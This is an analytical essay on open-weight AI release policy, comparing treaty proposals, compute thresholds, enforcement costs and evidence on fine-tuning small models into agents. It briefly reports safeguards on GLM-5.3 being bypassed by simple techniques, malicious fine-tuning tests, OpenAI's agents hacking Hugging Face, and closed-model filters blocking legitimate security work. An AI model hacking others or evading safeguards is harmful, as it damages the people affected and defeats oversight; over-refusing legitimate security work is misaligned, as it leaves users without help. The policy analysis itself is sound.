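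A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models, and assessors would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can. An open model could therefore hardly meet the requirements for systems strong in all three, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the off switch.

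Even so, this is the most permissive of the proposals. GPT-4 is on Aguirre's list of general systems but not on his lists of autonomous or intelligent ones, so a company could probably still publish a model of that class, subject to national rules about its uses. Most narrow models would face similar rules or none. But he would put a system with expertise in an especially risky subject, such as virology, in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

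Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can "easily" make it perform many-step tasks, but he doesn't define "easily". Adding scaffolding to a general model is easy, and some base models, such as K2-Horizon's, already have some training as agents. A model that qualifies as both autonomous and general needs a safety case and audits before release, so a regulator who read "easily" loosely would close most of the general models in the open tier.

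In the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, he counts a small language model among the least problematic kinds of AI. For powerful systems he wants strong restrictions on public release, comparable to those on the details of nuclear weapons and explosives. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since open operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. But he thinks any capability somebody develops will probably spread in the long run, because it is software and it is useful. On that view, restricting release delays that spread and gives people time to build defences.

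Aguirre also counts compute differently. A fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher. Suppose a group spends 10^22 FLOP fine-tuning an open model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would count only the 10^22, which needs no permission, while Aguirre would count slightly more than 10^25, which the group would have to report. His method is a better measure of the model the group ends up with, but it requires knowing the history of every model, and a group working privately on a few chips could choose not to report it.

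### What enforcement would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their treaty. The world would forgo some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would be harmed. Aguirre also grants that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". He replies with the argument from unequal mistakes, that people can still have the benefits later.

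The research ban is the least familiar of these burdens. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only about 5,000 people do frontier research at the top companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. That may be right for frontier models, but the methods that worry opponents of an open tier also include ways to improve small models, and far more people can work on those. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

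Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the alternative is worse. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, governments will have to monitor clusters that shrink just as fast, and eventually home computers. They regard that as morally undesirable even if it could work. A sudden advance would be harder to handle because it might give no warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

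They cite as precedents American secrecy law on nuclear weapons and the export controls that held back private cryptography until 1996. The second example partly undercuts their case, because the government eventually relaxed those controls and strong encryption is now widespread.

Watching small clusters would intrude on many more people than watching large data centres. The biggest sites are visible from satellites, but to find clusters of a few dozen chips, governments would use sales records, interviews with technicians, physical inspections, informants and sting operations. Article V gives them 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility, though an appendix allows two years for finding those with 16 to 100 chips. Smugglers have brought an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s into China, according to the same appendix, enough for roughly 6,000 to 60,000 clusters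 of 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues answer that very few individuals own more than sixteen H100s. Owners of larger clusters could keep legal title to their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and governments could pay for chips or subsidise electricity to encourage cooperation. This answers the concern well for hobbyists but less well for universities, whose larger clusters would come under government monitoring and whose mid-sized training runs would need inspectors from two foreign or rival powers.

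The draft presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits, whether by a careless laboratory or a secret weapons programme, is an attempt to build superintelligence. It allows states to respond to such attempts with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews them.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use the treaty to control its own people. The treaty provides for concentrating AI infrastructure, monitoring training and tracking researchers, and any of these could help an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues argue that the current course is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence that obeys them. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency.

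This reply compares the treaty with no restrictions. Someone could accept the reply and still prefer a treaty with less surveillance. Aguirre proposes one in which a handful of companies in the chip supply chain do most of the verification, using security features built into the chips. Officials would get usage data but no access to models or their training data. He concedes that critics will still raise privacy concerns, that at the national level the scheme resembles nationalising computation, and that it would cover smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves.

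The lighter monitoring also leaves more computing power unwatched. A cluster just below Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days at full speed to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, which MIRI wants to ban.

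## The case for keeping a lower tier open

Many people who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously would still let developers publish weaker models. Some want to use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which models stay closed. Others expect capable models to spread whatever governments do, and would rather prepare for that. People in both groups also worry about competition and concentrated power, but their safety arguments don't depend on those worries.

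### Openness that depends on danger

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented an early version of the first view. It argued that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that some models in the near future might be too dangerous to release.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, took a similar position in July 2026. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He was responding to critics who accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw its competitors after it did not sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had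 signed the letter after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

Amodei agrees that open models can carry more risk than closed ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and it might never release them. Some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei thought this would address neither danger, since legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to attempt a biological attack. He would restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests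 for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

That exemption amounts to a lower open tier. Amodei doesn't say where the line should be or what should happen to an open model that does badly in testing, though presumably its developer could not publish it. The larger difficulty is that Barnett counts a model as dangerous if other people could make it dangerous, and nobody would test an exempt model for that. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks and measuring the result, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

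Testing would also have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might agree to it where biological weapons are concerned. There was a small sign of progress in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. But in simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

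Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose levels of access between open and closed. Most models could stay open, including those already released. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other users could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't copy the weights. If no arrangement makes a model safe to release, it "must not be released at all". They accept that most of the world might then never have access to some models.

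Verified downloads look like the weakest of these steps, because one careless or dishonest researcher could make a restricted model permanently open. A sandbox avoids that, but somebody has to pay for the computing power, and researchers can do only what the operator allows.

### A few months' delay

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubts that such restrictions can hold capable models back for long. He argued in June 2026 that limits on American frontier models and chips would delay them by a few months at best. American laboratories already hide their models' reasoning to hinder distillation, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, yet the gap between closed and open models has not widened. Chinese developers have made real advances of their own, and cutting them off might push them to make more. Once one company shows that something is possible, others know what to work toward. The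 main training techniques are widely understood, and job advertisements reveal much of what the laboratories plan next.

Kapoor adds that people can improve a released model without a large training run, by fine-tuning it, running it for longer or writing better scaffolding. Restriction advocates make the same point, and Barnett concludes from it that developers should not release models that others could make dangerous. Kapoor instead concludes that a ban on new open models would come too late, because new kinds of misuse would keep emerging for years from the models people already have.

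Measurements of cyber capability fit his estimate of a few months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

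In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, made a jump in capability that AISI cautioned open models might not repeat. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, repeated it within five months. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, counts 50 working exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a security flaw) in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they cite CAISI as also rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

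All this evidence dates from a time when Chinese companies were free to train and publish large models. It is therefore strong evidence against a rule that closes only American models, but much weaker evidence against MIRI's draft treaty, under which China would stop large training runs too. Kapoor would presumably reply that no such treaty is in prospect, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty is missing. The claim that "restriction buys only months" is thus well supported for the restrictions governments have tried, but untested for the one the strictest advocates want.

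Kapoor would use the months of lead over foreign developers to give defenders broad access to the best AI, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. The lead helps protect a hospital's network only if somebody uses the time to repair it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants to move beyond debating how to deny attackers the most advanced models. Some governments may already think this way. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they accept that nobody can now confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

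Adaptation works best against frequent harms that leave survivors who can learn from them, as most cyberattacks do. Restriction advocates mainly fear a superintelligent system beyond human control, and nothing like a software update could fix that. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about hacking and still disagree about the closed tier, because they want it for different purposes.

People who doubt release rules don't always propose adaptation alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes control through computing hardware instead, though it concedes that governments could use such controls for surveillance or against inconvenient companies. MIRI's treaty also relies mainly on controlling chips, so the two proposals are closer on the means of control than on open release.

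### The models people already have

If GLM-5.3 is free to download, it is hard to see what harm a new 7-billion-parameter model could add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the risk they add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss and released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than other available models.

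This is a strong argument for small releases, except that it overlooks people who can't run GLM-5.3. A model that fits on a laptop gives them capability they didn't have, even if it is worse than GLM-5.3 at everything. It is also cheaper to fine-tune and to run in many copies.

Restriction advocates reply that the models already released become outdated, while new releases keep open models close to the frontier. If developers stopped publishing weights today, with the best open model four to seven months behind the frontier, that model would be 16 to 19 months behind in a year unless outsiders improved it. The gap stays at a few months only because somebody keeps publishing, as Z.ai did in June and again in August. Judging each release against the models already available, as OpenAI did, obscures the role of new releases in keeping the gap small. Petropoulos and colleagues, who favour tiered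 openness, also object that such a standard is a moving target.

The reply is right about the series of releases, but an old model becomes less dangerous only if defences improve. A hacking model from 2026 will find fewer vulnerabilities in software that defenders have repaired with the tools of 2028. A model that could help somebody make a pandemic virus would lose much less of its danger, because people's immunity doesn't improve the way software security does. Stopping new releases would therefore help against cyberattacks after a while, but against biological threats mainly by preventing the release of the first dangerous model.

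The argument from renewal is also much weaker against a low open tier than a high one, because a new release renews the stock of open models only if it is better for some purpose than those already available. Near-frontier releases clearly are. A model small enough for a low tier would have to outperform the large models already in circulation, or match them on much cheaper hardware. Whether it can depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

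Developers can also release stronger open models without training a new base model. Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, attributes the new model's stronger coding to post-training on the same underlying model. A ban on large pretraining runs would not have stopped that improvement. Stopping it would have required a limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, or on release.

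Renewal is also a problem for Barnett, whose permission to keep running existing models dates from June 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. If a later release fails his test, governments would have to monitor small clusters, which he hoped to avoid.

Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese developers would keep releasing new, less safe ones. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety.

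### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through a programming interface sees only its inputs and outputs. They need the weights to study the numbers inside the model as it works, or to retrain it and see whether a safeguard survives. AISI says that some safety research depends on access to weights, including part of its own work on model transparency. When DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, outside researchers could examine a near-frontier reasoning model without a company's permission.

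Advocates of restriction can answer that research only requires giving weights to researchers, not to everyone. Özcan and colleagues' sandboxes and verified downloads would support much of this research. Researchers can also work on the models already released.

That last answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that the stock of open models ages. If open models from 2026 will soon be too old to be a serious danger, researchers will also learn less from them about the frontier models of 2028. Advocates who use the argument from renewal should expect safety researchers to use it too. A developer that runs a sandbox also has some say over who may look for faults in its product.

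It is less clear how far this supports a low tier. Small models are cheap to study, and when a developer publishes everything, as the Olmo team does, researchers can trace a behaviour back to the training data. But dangerous behaviour may appear only in larger models. The research argument is strongest for near-frontier weights, but these are also the most dangerous to release, so access for vetted researchers looks like the best compromise there. Openly releasing small models may benefit research less, but it also carries less risk.

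### Defenders and attackers

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Microsoft published, points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet. By Amodei's account, the letter also argues that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if all went well.

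Defenders of open models can point to some real cases in computer security. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because questions about the incident set off the security filters of closed ones. A team at DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a closed model, flagged the team's request for a security scan.

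Advocates of restriction can cite Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Vetted access can therefore give defenders a head start that they would lose under open release. It also leaves out every defender who hasn't been approved when an attack comes, as the Hugging Face case shows. Faster vetting would help, but no company can vet all the millions of organisations that run software.

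There is still little evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, noted in early October that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That is mildly reassuring, although attackers rarely announce which model they used. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed later that month, and Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", but expected the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Disclosed flaws are at least partly the work of defenders, so the wave doesn't show which side gains more.

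Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which is a large model. A rule that left only small models open would have denied it to Hugging Face as well as to attackers. So the argument from defence, if it succeeds, supports a much higher open tier than most low-tier proposals do. A low tier offers defenders more ordinary help, such as a model that can search private records on a company's own computers without sending the records to anyone.

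### Claims that evidence could settle

These exchanges rest on several factual disagreements. Amodei's exemption for weaker models is safe only if those models stay weak, or if the threshold for exemption changes when they don't. Kapoor could accept that open models spread a great deal of capability, since he expects it to become widely available anyway. His position would be hard to defend if a restriction delayed some dangerous capability by years instead of months.

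| Subject | What restriction advocates claim | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A skilled group can turn a small or narrow open model into a capable general agent for a small fraction of the cost of training one from nothing | The gains stay within the tasks the group trained on, or the cost approaches that of starting afresh |
| Distillation | Learning from a stronger model's outputs improves open models faster than independent training gets cheaper | Students fall well short of their teachers on work that the copied outputs don't cover |
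| Open training tools | Public reward models, verifiers and AI judges let groups train agents that they otherwise couldn't | Groups do equally well with checks they write themselves |
| Fixed thresholds | Models below a fixed compute limit will reach the capabilities the closed tier withholds while withholding them still matters | Small-scale training levels off below those capabilities |
| Frontier compute | Dangerous capabilities will come within reach of groups that lack frontier-scale computing power | Those capabilities continue to require clusters that only a few companies and states own |
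| Rival states | Open small models speed up rivals' military or frontier programmes | Rivals already have models of their own that are as good for the purpose |
| Repair | No safeguard or release procedure can reduce the leak enough to make an open tier safe | A safeguard holds until removing it costs about as much as training a new model |

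## Fine-tuning small and narrow models into general agents

A group that wants to turn a small open model into a capable agent can train it on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or use reinforcement learning without a stronger model, letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing what works. Closed laboratories can't prevent the second method by hiding their models' outputs, but its measured gains have been modest so far. In experiments published in 2026, it usually added one to five percentage points to small open models' scores on software engineering tests. Newer open releases of similar size have improved by far more.

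### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of a hundred. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly fail, but over k independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. With p = 1%, the chance is 47% over 64 attempts and 92% over 256. If reinforcement learning then raises p to 60%, it has brought out, or elicited, an ability that pretraining left in the model. If p was zero, extra attempts would never have helped, and the training has created a new ability. In practice, a language model gives almost every output some tiny probability, so researchers treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails in some large, fixed number of attempts.

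The difference matters for any rule that relies on testing before release. If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities a model already has, testers can estimate what outsiders could make of the model by sampling it many times and seeing which tasks it ever gets right. If reinforcement learning also creates new abilities, a model could pass that test and still become dangerous after further training.

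Most of the evidence for elicitation comes from mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

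Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 10.0% to 19.3% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. To find the source of this gain, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next tokens, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting every base model answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even larger effect from fixing the first two tokens.

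The result about opening words is good evidence of elicitation, since one word can't contain much mathematics. The 4% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poor chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would also win more games, even if they didn't already have the skill.

The best evidence that fine-tuning can create new abilities comes from an artificial setting. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had found valid shortcuts that combined several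 rewriting steps into one. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B when simplifying logic circuits. But the small model built its shortcuts from steps it had learned in pretraining, and whether the shortcuts appeared depended on how the pretraining data arranged those steps.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that, in reasoning generally, reinforcement learning improves the parts of a task that a model can already do until it can complete a whole task that was previously out of reach. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes 0.6% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it completes 35%. The model has learned no new step, but its owner now has a working agent. Since agents' tasks often take dozens of steps, better reliability may be enough to support the case for restriction, even if reinforcement learning creates no new skills.

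Zhai and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B into an agent by giving it a search tool, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 questions. They tested it on 100 new questions that required using the result of one search to make the next. The model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 before training. When trained instead to imitate worked examples for the same 200 questions, it solved only 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the improvement over the original model rests on only six questions, five gained and one lost. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because reinforcement learning won on nine of the ten questions where the two methods differed.

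Reviewers of this literature also disagree. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) holds that the limits of base models "remain largely unbreached". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The second conclusion fits the experiments better. It also means that testers can't rely on repeated sampling to set a safe upper limit on what a model could learn, since 1,024 attempts per problem missed what Abdulsalam and colleagues' model could learn to do.

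### Learning from failed attempts

The usual algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, had a small coding model try to repair 63 deliberately broken programs, with four attempts at each. It failed all four attempts on 47 programs and succeeded in all four on 3, so it could learn only from the remaining 13. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, which helps explain why builders want stronger models as teachers.

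Some of these failures may be caused by flawed tasks, though. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked a public collection of software problems graded by hidden tests. Among the problems that their 9-billion-parameter model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to a problem's description, the model solved it about two more times in eight attempts, on average. A builder can therefore sometimes get past an apparent limit by improving the tasks, without needing a better model.

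### What further training has added

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained that model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 512 checked problems. Each run had 80 rounds of 16 problems, with 8 attempts at each problem, for a total of 10,240 attempts. They tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. None of the test problems came from the same software projects as the training problems, and the SWE-bench Pro problems also used other programming languages.

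Liang and colleagues applied self-play to Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. In this version of self-play, one copy of a model inserts bugs into working software and another learns to fix them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) introduced it with the eventual aim of exceeding human ability.

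| Starting model | Training | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | 512 software problems, 168–401 GPU-hours per run | SWE-bench Verified, 397 problems | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| | | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (Liang and colleagues) | Self-play starting from 101 software problems | SWE-bench Pro | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| | | TerminalBench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 11.0 | 13.1 |
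| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhai and colleagues) | 200 search questions, 1,000 steps | Linked searches, solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 81 |

Even these gains probably depended partly on stronger models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find the faulty problems. Without that check, the same training raised the SWE-bench Verified score to only 60.2% and left the SWE-bench Pro score roughly unchanged. Liang and colleagues' self-play appears to have started with a warm-up on outputs from Kimi K3, a much larger open model. Their gain on SWE-bench Pro is also about as large as the variation between repeated tests. When they added a teacher throughout training, the scores rose to 31.7% and 17.2%.

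Other groups report gains of similar size. One stage of reinforcement learning in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) added 1.0 point on SWE-bench Verified with one kind of scaffolding and 2.4 with another. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) brought Qwen3-14B to 32.1% on the same benchmark using only the results of software tests as rewards, and to 34.7% by also having the model compare its own attempts. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a different set of software problems, the two versions scored only 6.3% and 8.1%. With software tests alone, training for 400 steps instead of 270 raised the SWE-bench Verified score by about a point but lowered the SWE-bench-Live Lite score by almost as much, so some of what the model learned late in training may have suited only one kind of problem.

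Computing power isn't much of an obstacle. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate in the Olmo team's estimate, a run on Qwen3.5-9B costs about $340 to $800. Two runs in *CompactionRL* (2026), which trains coding agents on long tasks, took 960 and 1,472 GPU-hours, or about $1,900 and $2,900. Wu and colleagues needed 64 GPUs for six to eight days, or $18,000 to $25,000. With sixteen comparable chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, a group could finish the longest of the Qwen3.5-9B runs in about a day and Wu and colleagues' longest in about a month. These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and the work of preparing tasks.

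The choice of starting model matters much more than self-play training. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size, scored 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 42.1% on TerminalBench without any of their training. A builder who switched to it would have gained about 11 and 31 points on the two tests, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 from self-play.

The same pattern appears across studies. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified than Qwen3-14B did after a week of training on 64 GPUs, although the two groups tested them somewhat differently. Most of the agentic ability of a model fine-tuned by outsiders therefore seems to come from what the developer did before release, which may include distillation and training on records of agents at work. This supports restriction advocates' worry about new releases more than their worry about what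 outsiders do to older models.

### Small releases that are already agents

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model for agents that run on a user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) suggests using it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants. Meta distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, so it doesn't show what a builder can do without one. But a builder who starts with Muse Glimmer may have little to do, because it only has to be connected to existing scaffolding. A compressed version takes up 17 gigabytes and runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta measured an average loss of about 1% from the compression. The model's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, compares it with two other open models of about the same size.

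| Test (%) | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| DeepSearch QA (research questions) | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest closed models of late 2025, at 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Two of these small models have passed that score, though with different scaffolding. This fits a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. *SWE-TRACE* also used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring a 4-billion-parameter model to 38.9% and a 30-billion-parameter one to 63.5%.

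SWE-bench Verified scores can make small models look closer to the frontier of late 2026 than they are. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues note, OpenAI decided in February that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability, partly because many of the problems that models still fail have faulty tests. A strong model can't score far above a weaker one on such a benchmark. Meta's biology tests leave more room for a lead, and the near-frontier Kimi K3 is clearly ahead on them. It scored 48.0% on a test of practical virology, compared with 37.0% for Muse Glimmer.

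Meta does not count Muse Glimmer as "Frontier AI" under its safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. A release rule with a similar definition would leave Muse Glimmer in the open tier even though it is already an agent. In October, Meta also published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later and larger model in the family, along with software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Builders who can afford the hardware therefore no longer need to start from Muse Glimmer.

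### What each kind of narrow or small model gives a builder

All the agents in these experiments began as general models that could already read and write English and code. The experiments included no models trained from scratch on protein structures, speech or weather, so the results don't support the idea that such a model could become a general agent.

There is good reason to doubt that a narrow model can be fine-tuned into a general agent. A protein-structure model takes in sequences of amino acids and produces the positions of atoms. It cannot write a search query, so it would fail at every attempt to act as an agent, and reinforcement learning would have no successes to strengthen. A developer would first have to add a vocabulary and train the model on an enormous amount of text, which amounts to pretraining a language model. The case is less clear for speech recognisers, because they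 do produce text. Some developers also build speech systems on general language models, and those systems are not strictly narrow.

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that someone might combine expert models of domains such as code and biology into one model with all their abilities. They called combining models on that scale "highly speculative", and the methods they cited combined fine-tuned versions of one shared base model, which already had the general ability. A narrow model is more useful as a tool for a general agent, which can run a protein-structure program much as a biologist would. That could be dangerous in its own right, but the generality comes from the agent.

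A general model that a company sells as a narrow product is a different matter. Companies often fine-tune such models by adding a small correction to each large table of weights and leaving the original numbers alone:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original table, and B and A are two thin tables whose product is the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which this method cut the number of trained parameters in a version of GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000. The sum still includes whatever W contributed to the model's general ability. If the company publishes the correction as a separate file, a user can run the model without it.

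Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their search agent in this way. Both before and after training, it could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems within 64 attempts, although the training included no mathematics. Narrow training can erode other skills. After Liang and colleagues trained their model on a teacher model's software repairs, its TerminalBench score fell from 11.0% to 9.8%, though a difference that small could be noise. But a slight loss leaves most of the general base intact, and a builder could probably reverse it with a little more training.

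How much general capability a narrow product spreads depends mainly on whether its base model is already public. If a hospital supplier fine-tunes a Qwen model to read medical scans and publishes the result, a builder who wants a general model can download the original and gains almost nothing from the supplier's version. If the supplier starts from a closed model, publishing the result gives outsiders most of the capability of a model they could not download before. A regulator would need to ask which model the developer started from, because it can't be inferred from the product's advertised purpose.

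Most of the support for the objection comes from small general models, but the ones in these experiments may not be small in training compute. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, for instance, would take 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the MIRI draft's training limit. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models had been growing about threefold a year. The best starting models for agents could therefore exceed a strict compute limit, and their results can't be carried over to the weaker models under it.

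### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Advocates and their critics could settle much of this dispute by choosing a benchmark score and comparing the cost of reaching it from a released model with the cost of reaching it from scratch. A rough comparison is already possible for a score of 60% on the 397 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B and passed that score for at most about $800 of computing per run. Training Olmo 3 32B from scratch cost about $2.75 million, and there is no evidence that it would reach 60%. On these figures, starting from the released model saves more than 99.9% of the cost.

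That number overstates how much capability spread through the release of Qwen3.5-9B. The model already scored 57.2% before further training, so the $800 of training added only the last few points. Without Qwen3.5-9B, a builder would have used another open model. A model that scores 60% on a test of software repairs also isn't necessarily a general agent.

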